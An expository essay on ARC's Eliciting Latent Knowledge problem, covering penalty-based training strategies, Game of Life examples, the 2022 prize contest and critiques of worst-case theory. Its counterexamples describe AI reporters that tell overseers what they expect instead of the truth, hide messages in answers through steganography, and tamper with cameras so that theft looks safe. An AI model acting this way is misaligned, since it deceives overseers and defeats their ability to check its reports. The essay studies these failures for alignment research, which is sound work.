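A later theorem supports the decision to look beyond behaviour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model an AI's training with causal influence diagrams, networks of variables that include the AI's decisions and its score. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather. The developers have readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, but no record of sunshine. They can grade an answer about sunshine only by what the readings suggest, so the AI's score can't depend directly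 on whether the sun was shining.

Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it would get the best possible expected score under any change in its environment. They prove that a training strategy that doesn't favour some robustly capable AIs over others may produce one that simulates the graders, even if the graders never make a mistake during training. The theorem makes precise what the 2021 report argued from examples, and it covers every strategy that depends only on behaviour. It shows that these strategies can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't imply that a dishonest AI is likely. It also doesn't rule out penalties on how an AI arrives at its answers, because a strategy with such a penalty favours some equally capable AIs over others.

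### The penalty on complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary that matches each human concept to a pattern in the predictor. The dictionary sounds shorter, so Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing the reporter for complexity, measured, for example, by the sum of its squared parameters.

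Christiano had already worked out why this might fail in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. Suppose the human's model has a set of possible histories *s*, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what an observer would see in each history. The AI has its own histories *s*′, with P′ and O′. Given a question *q* and an observation ω, the two reporters compute

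HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)))

In the first formula, the reporter works out which human-style histories fit the observation and answers from those. In the second, it works out which of the AI's histories fit, translates them into human terms with *c*, and then answers. Because the AI already has P′ and O′, the comparison is between the complexity of P and O, which describe the human's model, and the complexity of *c*. Christiano said that *c* might turn out to be simple, and that he wasn't very confident it would be more complex than P and O.

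The report's counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. Making the predictor larger doesn't make people more complicated, so the human simulator stays the same size, but the dictionary may get longer. If the predictor describes a room in terms of solid objects, counting the people in it is fairly easy. Counting them is harder if the predictor uses molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or fields.

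The preference can flip, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, however big the predictor is. Suppose also that the full dictionary takes one bit per 100 nodes in the predictor's net, and a smaller dictionary covering only questions about diamonds takes one bit per 10,000 nodes.

| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator (bits) | Full translator (bits) | Diamond-only translator (bits) |
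|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 10 million nodes in the predictor, the full translator's penalty is 900,000 bits lower than the human simulator's. At 100 million the penalties are equal, and beyond that training favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also consider using a separate reporter for each kind of question, but this only postpones the problem, because the diamond-only translator has the lower penalty only until the predictor reaches 10 billion nodes. Making the penalty ten times stronger wouldn't help either, because it would multiply both reporters' penalties by ten.

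The breaker needs the translator's complexity to keep growing until it exceeds the simulator's. The report concedes that the example with atoms and fields isn't realistic and that the growth must eventually stop because the physical world has finite complexity. Its authors think that other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation might already be complex for the deep-learning models of 2021. They don't estimate how large a predictor would have to be for the translator to become more complex than the simulator.

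### Cells and gliders

To show that they could make such arguments more precise, Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The example came from a week someone spent working with Christiano. The resulting post, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes itself as incomplete, and the ELK report replaced it.

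In the report's version, the predictor knows the rules of the game. It keeps a probability for each possible history of the cells, drops the histories that don't fit what it has observed, and uses the rest to forecast. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and from these counts they have built a folk physics of objects. One object, which they call a D, has a count of five and moves diagonally. Players of the game know this pattern of live cells as a glider. The people also know of "Active" regions, which give off a D on about 2 per cent of steps.

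Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator has a list of the cell patterns that correspond to human objects. It looks for the glider pattern in each history to which the predictor still gives some probability, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator turns each history into counts, works out what a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results.

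Translating a five-cell glider is easy, but the objects people care about might consist of thousands or millions of cells. The translator's list would then have to specify every cell, and the translator would have to check them all whenever it answered a question. The human simulator needs only the folk physics, which Christiano and colleagues assume grows more slowly than the patterns do. For large enough objects, the translator could therefore be both more complex and slower than the simulator.

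The example is more concrete than the diamond, since anyone can see the right answer to each question. But it isn't a proof, because the slower growth of the folk physics is an assumption. The argument also needs the large patterns to be irregular, since a regular one might have a short description however many cells it had.

### Penalties on time and on looking too late

The builder next proposes penalizing the reporter's computation time rather than its size. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work through the human model, while the direct translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already inferred.

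A huge predictor is a problem here as well, because if it has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them. But this time the computation needed by the human simulator can grow too, because the simulator does the best inference it can, and inference can be arbitrarily hard. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, and this advantage might last as predictors grow.

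The breaker replies that the training questions may not require hard inference. Some real problems are nearly impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the translator fails on those too, so they don't distinguish the two reporters. The builder would need questions that are very hard to answer with human concepts but easy to answer from what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone could collect such questions. They call this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones and leave the matter open.

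ARC also tries penalizing reporters for relying on conclusions the predictor reaches late. If the predictor works things out in order, the finished video comes last, and an honest reporter shouldn't have to wait for it. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the picture tears. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will tear, because that determines what a person watching would believe. So the builder lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce those values, as well as for the reporter's own computation.

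The counterexample is a more careful thief, who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not go on to take it. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. It then answers "safe" without working out whether the thief takes the diamond. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, training may favour it.

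This bad reporter searches for both the truth and what people will believe, and uses whichever it finds first. It is no longer a pure human simulator, because the penalty has forced it to contain something like a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues regard this as progress, because it might be possible to remove the shortcuts and keep the translator.

### Penalties on fitting too many predictors

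Suppose the direct translator detects a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 in the predictor are equal. The same check would be meaningless in a predictor whose nodes are arranged differently. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that stores the video in the same way. The builder can therefore penalize a reporter more heavily the more predictors it would work with.

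The idea goes back to Christiano's earlier proposal, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, in which the complexity of honest answering was supposed to "pay for itself". A collaborator's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found many problems with it and ways to patch some of them. So ARC's search involved some patching, at least on the builder's side.

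The direct translator's extra complexity could be offset if the translator also helps to describe the predictor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor takes 50 million bits to describe, the direct translator 3 million and the human simulator 1 million. A penalty on the reporter's complexity alone would favor the simulator. But anyone who knows human concepts and has the translator also knows a good deal about the predictor. If that knowledge shortens the predictor's description by 4 million bits, the predictor and translator together take 50 + 3 − 4 = 49 million bits, while the predictor and simulator take 51 million. The report's algorithm searches for the simplest other predictor that the reporter's answers would fit, and credits the reporter for any complexity in the real predictor that it helps to explain.

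The breaker replies with a human simulator that memorizes a description of the predictor, spot-checks before each answer that it has the right one, and outputs nonsense if the check fails. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it gets full credit, and the check takes hardly any time. It must store the description, which takes many bits if the predictor is complex. But some enormous predictors have short descriptions, just as the Game of Life needs only a few rules however many cells there are. If a predictor took only half a million bits to describe, a 3-million-bit translator could save at most half a million bits by explaining it, which would never be enough to match the human simulator.

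Christiano and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own counterexample. A good predictor also has to know the initial state of the world, including facts about people, and those facts aren't simple. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

### Penalties on inconsistent answers

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. In the report's example, the vault's actions sometimes have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeated access to one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X often leads to tampering. Given X, it assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People can see X but don't know that it matters, so they give tampering and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance each.

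When the predicted picture shows a safe diamond, the human simulator reasons as a person would. Either tampering or a safe diamond would explain the picture, so it treats the two as about equally likely and almost never reports both. Over all the cases with X, it reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time and a safe diamond about 25 per cent of the time. If these reports were independent, both would appear in about 6 per cent of cases, but they appear together in well under 1 per cent. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern, because the two events are independent in the predictor's model. The builder can penalize suspicious correlations of this kind.

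Christiano and colleagues hope that it would be too hard for a dishonest reporter to keep its answers consistent. They compare this to a result about interactive proofs in theoretical computer science. A checker with little computing power can verify far more by questioning two provers who can't talk to each other than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the other was asked.

A reporter could find the correlations that people would check and adjust its answers to hide them. To choose the right adjustments, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. That seems to require running the predictor many times, so cheating would take a lot of computation. But the breaker suggests that if the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal many of the same human errors with almost no added computation. ARC calls this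 argument "very far from watertight" and says that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

Their favourite unfinished idea follows from this one. A direct translator and a human simulator might both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Suppose the reporter always predicts that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. The reason might be that each fact has its own neuron and a strong connection joins the two, or that the reporter searched for a story people would find consistent. If training could examine the reasons, it could reward the first kind. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say what a "reason" is, but ARC took up this line of work in 2022.

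### A narrower problem and a list of exceptions

The counterexamples to better data exclude a whole class of proposals. Each time the builder found labels that would catch the bad reporter, the breaker had to replace it with a more capable one. By the end, the bad reporter could match any label that people could produce and understand within the budget, including labels from schemes that nobody had yet proposed. Much as in the teacher's method in Lakatos's dialogue, the counterexamples exposed a hidden lemma, which was that somebody can label cases beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues were a little hard on themselves when they wrote that they were back to square one. They had moved from asking which examples to label to the narrower question of how anyone could recognize a correct translation, though other researchers had already asked it.

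The counterexamples to the penalties were more mixed. One recurring problem is that the translator's penalty may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends mostly on the human model. This is a general obstacle for penalties based on complexity, computation time and consistency. But the careful thief and the reporter that memorizes its predictor each counter one particular penalty, and they look more like the exceptions that Beta kept adding to Euler's formula.

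Christiano and colleagues say something similar, though they take it as good news. They had thought that the "hard core" of the problem (meaning its central difficulty, not Lakatos's protected beliefs) was to find any loss function that favors the direct translator. After writing the report, they thought several of their methods could do this in the simplest cases. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones, and they said nobody had found a counterexample that cleanly captured one. If they were right, ELK might have been closer to a solution than it looked. But the lack of such a counterexample also means that the rounds with penalties had not yet revealed the kind of general obstacle that the rounds with data had.

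The report has little to offer anyone who doesn't care about ELK. It contains no theorems or experiments, but it does give some practical advice, which is to train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. This makes sense even without a worst-case solution, provided that nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues is a more substantial result. It came from other people more than four years later, but they were trying to formalize the problem this report posed, so the search deserves some of the credit.

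ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be a good deal closer either to solving ELK or to understanding what made it difficult. Many outcomes would fit that forecast, and the counterexamples are even harder to prove wrong. The one about complexity requires that translation eventually become more complex than simulating a person, and experiments could in principle measure how the complexity of translation grows as networks get larger. But because the report doesn't say at what point translation should become the more complex of the two, a network in which it was still simpler would not count against the counterexample.

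## The 2022 prize contest and its 197 proposals

Until the end of 2021, mostly the same few people played both builder and breaker. In January 2022, ARC opened the game to anyone and offered money for proposals that got past its list of counterexamples.

The Alignment Research Center announced prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies submitted by mid-February. A proposal could win without solving ELK. It earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample listed so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the test case to defeat it. The top prize was for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC was also willing to pay for good ideas it already knew, and for entrants who broke their own proposals in a novel way, because it wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute. In *Consider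 trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu.

The list described a world with nine unhelpful features. A proposal had to work with all nine at once, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. Most of the features came from the 2021 report. For example, translation could be arbitrarily complex, and a short description could generate an enormous predictor. The last three concerned tampering. People might see nothing suspicious in the AI's actions, there might be no later action that would expose what it had done, and its steps might not resemble any tampering that people could detect.

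### Sensors, experiments and brittle plans

Some of these features were responses to proposals made before the contest. ARC gave retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit, and then required new entrants to deal with the relevant counterexamples.

One early idea was to add sensors that the predictor would never have to forecast. The people labelling the data would see their readings and might notice tampering that the main camera missed. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the breaker replies that a human simulator could predict the extra sensors too, and then give the answer a person would infer from all the readings.

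Another idea was to have an AI design an experiment that would show afterwards whether anything was wrong. The breaker imagines an army of tiny machines that have replaced everything in the room with fakes. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and produce a yolk. The AI's experiment could also tamper with the room itself and make an innocent situation look suspicious. A builder might try to solve this by counting steps, since exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that tampering that lasts 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. Tampering that lasts 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but tampering that lasts 1,100 steps takes 100, which is about as many as the shortest attempt from scratch. If the tampering lasts any longer, the tampered room looks safer than an untouched one.

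A third hope was that secret tampering would resemble clumsy tampering, so that people could recognize it by analogy. The breaker's answer uses a hash, which is a short code computed from a long piece of data. Changing the data almost always changes the code. The AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless the hash of its next 50,000 actions matches a stored value. Changing one action then stops the AI, so no slightly different plan leads to a visible version of the same tampering.

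ARC claimed only that these failures were possible and did not try to estimate how likely they were. People had proposed the strategies as things that might help in practice, and the counterexamples don't rule that out.

### The results

ARC announced its first awards for proposals received before 14 January. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had submitted 30 distinct proposals, and ARC paid out $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. It would also have given Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

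The contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was a little under $8,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had reserved for a proposal that was both new and especially good.

Under the award rule, a proposal could win a prize only if the breaker needed a new pessimistic assumption to defeat it. The 32 prizes represent fewer than 32 new assumptions, because many winners had similar ideas, which ARC answered with the same counterexample. ARC's list of winning proposals names 29 entries in six families, counting two by Karnofsky.

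| Strategy | Entries named | What the breaker assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | A reporter can encode information in details that people can't check |
| Let the reporter depend on only a little of the predictor | 6 | It can take less of the predictor to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 | The predictor can acquire an entirely new way of predicting |
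| Compress the predictor's state | 2 | A compressor can simulate a person and store that person's beliefs |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 | A small change inside the predictor can stand for a large change in the world |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | 1 | A reporter can recognize an intervention and fake its effects |

ARC warned that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Among other things, it had to judge whether an assumption was new.

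### Making the reporter useful to another AI

The most popular family of proposals grew out of the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same.

This fails because a reporter can vary its answers in ways that have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond. It can work out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then use the predictor's internal state to pick one at random. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honorable mentions.

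The prize-winning version rewards the reporter for useful answers. In its most common form, a second AI uses the answers to try to guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers passing through its network, and the reporter scores well if the answers help. Random answers shouldn't help much, because a second AI with limited computing power couldn't easily work backwards from the chosen situation to the activations that determined it. Honest answers should be easier to use, since they describe what the predictor knows in a simple form.

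Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission*, built this idea into the system's design. Their predictor has to make its forecasts by questioning the reporter, so it can't use anything the reporter leaves out. A human simulator leaves out everything the AI understands better than people do, so the forecasts should be worse where that understanding matters. They also warned that the predictor might simply ask what the input was, or that the reporter might pass along information people couldn't read. Penalizing long answers and questions that didn't sound human might prevent this, but could make the system less competitive.

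Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called steganography, and a reporter has easy ways to do it. Suppose there are eight equally natural ways to word each answer. The choice of wording can then carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a thousand answers can carry 3,000 bits without a single change of meaning. The reporter can also use questions that people can't answer. If the true answer to some question is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, it conveys on average only

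−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

whereas "yes" and "no" used as an arbitrary code can convey a full bit. Training for usefulness could therefore favour the code over the truth. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so it didn't count this as a substantive new assumption and gave proposals with this weakness an honorable mention at most.

The winners in this family had some way to close these channels. Many stripped out the wording, or asked only questions with a few possible answers. They also required answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make each one up separately. In *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, Hoagy Cunningham, one of the winners, describes a "Synonymizer", a model that rewrites text, or even turns it into a picture, changing everything except the meaning.

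To defeat these proposals, the breaker assumes that a reporter can hide its message in the choice of an imaginary world. Many consistent worlds fit everything in the video, and the reporter uses a code to choose which one to describe. It could give any answer about the dark side of the moon, for example, because nothing in the vault depends on it. A builder can avoid questions about the moon, but when people can't rule out tampering, many relevant details are also undetermined. One of these is whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the answer to the question the owner cares about may become part of the code.

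ARC admitted that encoding information this way while keeping the whole story consistent might not be computationally practical. But it could imagine cases where it was, and under worst-case rules that was enough to defeat the proposals. Builders could revive the largest family of winning proposals by proving that such codes are always much harder to compute than honest answers.

Cunningham accepted that hidden codes were the biggest flaw in his entry and continued the builder–breaker game by proposing to train several AIs and make each continue from notes written by another. The AIs would share the ordinary meanings of words, but each would probably have invented its own code, so the hidden part would be nonsense to the others. He expected the codes to converge eventually but thought much less information would get through in the meantime. After answering one more objection, he wrote "Counterexample: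 ?" and guessed that the next objection would be that his increasingly complicated system was too hard to make competitive.

### Requiring small changes to have small effects

Marks was the only winner ARC listed under continuity. The idea starts with a robber who covers the camera with a screen playing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second. Suppose the tenth is the first attempt in which the whole movement happens between two frames of the video.

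The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, and the direct translator gives nearly the same answer for both. The human simulator reports a theft on the ninth attempt, because a person would see the screen move, but a safe diamond on the tenth. It has to work out what a person would infer about the world from the picture, so its answers can change suddenly even when the picture changes smoothly with the world.

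A builder can therefore penalize reporters that change their answers a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. If R(*s*) is the reporter's answer about the position of some object when the predictor is in state *s*, one could write such a penalty as

|R(*s*₁) − R(*s*₂)| / ‖*s*₁ − *s*₂‖

for pairs of states *s*₁ and *s*₂ that are close together. The top is the change in the answer, and the bottom is the distance between the states.

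The breaker replies that the distance between two of the predictor's internal states may be a poor measure of how much the situations they represent differ. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, in which case adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" would barely change the list, even though the diamond would no longer be there. The direct translator's answers would then also have to change abruptly, and some human simulators' answers may change less.

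Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might help, but ARC wasn't sure that a smooth representation always exists, because the world can change abruptly. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can determine where it will be a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator, and no entrant had supplied one. This counterexample applies to Marks's proposal and to any other penalty that treats distance between internal states as a measure of how different two situations are.

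### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Three winning entries, including one by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, tried to solve the problem of complexity by building up to a large predictor gradually. The builder trains a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more capable than the last, with a matching reporter for each. The builder penalizes each reporter for how much it differs from the one before, so the total complexity of the last reporter doesn't matter.

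Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and that the direct translator takes 100,000 bits for the first predictor and grows by 100,000 with each later one. By the twentieth predictor the translator takes 2,000,000 bits, so a penalty on total complexity would favour the simulator. A penalty on changes favours the honest translator at every step, because updating it takes 100,000 bits, while replacing it with a simulator would take 1,000,000.

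The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new mode, a fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for instance, a predictor that tracks individual cells might start to reason about gliders too. It can do this smoothly by averaging the forecasts from both modes and giving the new one very little weight at first. But the direct translator can't grow smoothly, because it needs a dictionary for the new mode as soon as that mode appears. If the dictionary takes 3,000,000 bits, it takes fewer bits to keep the old translator for the old mode and add a human simulator for the new one. The resulting reporter is honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor stores a particular fact.

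A builder might hope that the predictor would contain its own translator between cells and gliders, which the reporter could reuse. ARC replied that in its hard cases translation is more complex than either mode, so the predictor would perform better if it used those bits to improve the new mode. It also noted that many machine-learning researchers hold an optimistic view much like this proposal, in which a system that is honest early in training stays honest because staying honest takes only small updates. The counterexample shows that this view depends on new modes not appearing suddenly during training, and researchers could look for such modes in real networks as they train.

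### The rest of the winning ideas

Most of the proposals that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could use were vulnerable to a counterexample similar to the careful thief from the 2021 report. The two counterexamples weren't technically the same, but ARC said they had identical structure and was unsure whether to count them as one. Most of these proposals also had other components that took more work to break.

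The compression entries tried to keep enough of the predictor's state to answer many questions while discarding the information a reporter would need in order to guess a viewer's beliefs. The breaker imagines a compressor that first simulates the viewer and then keeps only the viewer's beliefs about those questions, although ARC wasn't sure any computer could do this efficiently.

Abram Demski's entry proposes making the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later computation, and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks one fixed place for signs of such a change, treats the change as a coded instruction to pretend the new answer is true, and simulates what a person would say if it were.

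Some proposals that received honorable mentions would reject any reporter that helps another model predict human behaviour. The breaker responds by obfuscating the human simulator so that nobody can adapt it for that purpose. ARC returned to this kind of obfuscation in its 2024 work, which includes proofs.

ARC also describes a scheme in which the predictor saves effort by handing part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human model. The need for useful help would presumably give the predictor a reason to describe the situation honestly. But it could also get that help by describing a made-up room with a computer in the corner, running exactly the calculation it wants done, and saying that everything depends on the computer's output. The AI would then do the calculation without receiving any information about the real room.

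Many other entrants suggested remedies that ARC thought its earlier arguments covered. Requiring several reporters to agree helps only if some are already honest. Training in simulations, where the truth is known, requires the simulations to be extremely realistic. If an AI learns to generate them, the builder needs to solve ELK for that AI too.

### Mapped problem or exhausted method?

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries and said several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. The families of proposals in its report covered about 90 per cent of the submissions.

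The optimistic reading is that ARC had mapped the problem well. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch are marked. If nearly all are, the ecologists have probably caught most of the fish. Similarly, if nearly two hundred proposals contain few unfamiliar ideas, few simple ideas may be left.

This reasoning requires the second catch to be independent of the first, and here it wasn't. The entrants had read the same report, with the same examples of good moves. ARC had told them that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that it was most interested in penalties that depended on a model's internal structure. Anyone who followed this advice was likely to explore the same kinds of ideas.

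Most people also didn't need long to come up with a proposal. Karnofsky estimated that his took him 20 to 30 hours, including time spent understanding the problem, and a member of ARC's staff expected many experienced alignment researchers to produce one in under an hour. A contest lasting a few weeks is a reasonable search for ideas that come quickly, but it provides much less evidence about ideas that would take a specialist a year. When a reader asked about the results, ARC's researchers said that after about nine months of work they thought they had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't found any core obstruction. One of them put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about a third, down from the even odds that Christiano had given in December.

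The counterexamples are better evidence of progress than the number of entries. Each new assumption can also be read as a condition under which a strategy might work. Continuity might be enough if nearby states of the predictor always represent similar situations, and a sequence of reporters might be enough if predictors never acquire new modes suddenly. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue uses a similar method but has a proof to go with each condition. Nobody had proved that any of ARC's candidate strategies would work even if its condition held, and ARC kept looking for a strategy that needed no such condition.

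The growing list also helped the breaker. Each time a proposal got past the list, ARC could add another assumption, and the next proposal had to survive a world in which all the assumptions were true. Each added assumption made that world less likely, and ARC didn't know whether the computations required by the compression and steganography counterexamples were feasible.

ARC committed in advance to a prize scale, describing what an exceptional proposal would look like and how much it would pay for one. Nobody earned the top prize, which is mild evidence that the contest didn't change the problem much, although ARC was both sponsor and judge.

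### What entrants thought they had learned

Most of the later praise was for what the contest taught people. Karnofsky said he hadn't found anything he would be excited about as progress on alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it, which had been his goal. Another entrant, then new to AI safety, wrote in a later review that the main benefit had been seeing ARC's method at work. The entrant recalled weekend retreats devoted to ELK and people trading strategies over lunch and dinner in Berkeley. The same review guessed that at least a hundred people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly more than five hundred. One of the entrant's friends came to work on the contest, then moved to Berkeley and took a research job at Anthropic.

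The same reviewer was concerned that many participants were unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment, or what would remain if somebody solved it. The reviewer also sympathized with the worry that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking. They would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they improved the odds, rather than discard each one after a single failure.

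These benefits would remain even if nobody ever solved ELK, though they depended more on a clear problem and prize money than on any of the counterexamples. Another reviewer valued the episode for giving people a better sense of how quickly, or slowly, this kind of research moves, and added that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem.

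## The complaint that worst-case theory makes no predictions

ARC decided the contest by argument, and nobody had to train a reporter to win or lose. Some researchers find it hard to trust work done this way, because they can't see what would show that it had gone wrong. Their complaint runs roughly as follows:

1. The breaker only has to describe a plausible failure, even if it is an unlikely one.
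2. The players decide what is plausible.
3. So no experiment can overturn a counterexample. If a hundred real networks gave honest answers, the breaker could say that the next one might not.
4. A defeated strategy doesn't count against the search either, because another strategy might work.

If all this is right, no observation can count against the programme. This version of the complaint combines objections that readers raised after Christiano described his method in 2021. Several of these readers liked the method and wanted to know how to use it.

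### What would refute a worst-case claim

A builder claims that a training strategy will produce an honest reporter no matter how the predictor reasons. This claim is easy to refute because one counterexample is enough. Algorithm designers often make such claims, and *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay by a member of the group that worked on ELK, recommends making them as definite as possible. For example, the claim that an algorithm can sort any list of *n* numbers in fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons is more definite than the claim that it is "fast enough".

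Suppose someone makes this promise for a method that compares every pair of numbers. For a list of 64, the limit is 2 × 64 × 6 = 768 comparisons, but the method makes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. The promise is therefore false, however rarely anyone sorts 64 numbers.

The breaker claims that a certain situation could arise, and a contradiction in that situation would refute the claim. A contradiction refuted the first version of Christiano's story about an AI that simulates every atom in a world containing its own computer, and he replaced it with a repaired version.

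A strategy that survived the game would also imply that no real network trained with it ever tells a blatant lie about something it knows. That prediction would be unusually bold for machine learning, and a single such lie would refute it. But ARC doesn't have such a strategy, so for now there is no prediction to test.

One reader noticed that computer scientists had already automated a similar game, called counterexample-guided synthesis. They use it to find a program *s* that is correct on every input *w*:

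∃*s* ∀*w* Correct(*s*, *w*)

Trying every input may be impossible, so the computer keeps a short list of inputs. It finds a program that is correct on the list, searches for an input on which that program fails, adds that input to the list and tries again. Suppose it needs a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its list contains only the pair (3, 1). The program "return *a*" works on this list, but the search finds that it fails on (1, 3). "Return *b*" fails on (3, 1), so the computer has to find a program that works on both pairs, such as "return *a* if *a* is larger, otherwise return *b*".

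In ELK, *s* is a training strategy, *w* is a possible world, and the list is ARC's list of counterexamples. If no strategy could handle all the worlds already on the list, none could handle every possible world, and the search would have failed. So the search can fail, contrary to the complaint. But ARC's players have to judge whether a world is plausible and whether the reporter lied, whereas a computer checks programs against an exact definition of correctness.

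### Imagined models and real ones

Many people doubt that stories about simulated atoms or logical deductions have much to do with neural networks. Christiano's reply resembles ARC's defence of its Bayes nets. He thinks a method that fails on simple reasoning probably won't work on complex reasoning, because he hasn't seen any alignment method that needs complexity in order to work.

He adds that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have the property everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part of a model has a 90 per cent chance of being easy to understand, independently of the others. In a model with 50 parts, at least one is almost certain to be easy to understand, but the chance that they all are is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Greater size therefore hurts a method that needs to understand every part,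 though it helps one that needs to understand only a single part.

This is a good reason to distrust a method that nobody can get to work on simple models, but it is weaker evidence that the method would fail on real ones. Christiano was generalizing from the methods he had seen by 2021, and under the worst-case rule he would have rejected any method that relied on some regular feature of real networks.

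Another reader worried about the opposite mistake, that a method could work on all the toy cases and then fail in practice. Christiano didn't rule this out. He thought alignment researchers were a long way from an algorithm that could handle even the toy cases, and he suspected that such an algorithm would have the right basic structure. He expected practical work to take far more effort than the theory, even if the theory went very well.

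### When is a failure story good enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, asked how Christiano knew when a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for another algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", so his bar was pretty low.

Shah then described a story that always seemed to meet the standard. Developers use an algorithm A to train a model M to do X, but never think of some circumstance C. The model learns a rule of thumb, H, that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C, and then C happens. Nobody can think of every circumstance, so this story works against any algorithm, and if it counts as a counterexample, the breaker always wins.

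Christiano thought the story was incomplete. He wanted to know what about H and C makes the model do something terrible. He would also ask why training would produce this model, and might refute the story by showing that some other model does better on the training data or is easier to learn. Such questions have fairly good answers for the human simulator. It follows a definite rule, the rule explains why it does well in training, and it fails when the camera shows something false. Shah's story includes none of these details.

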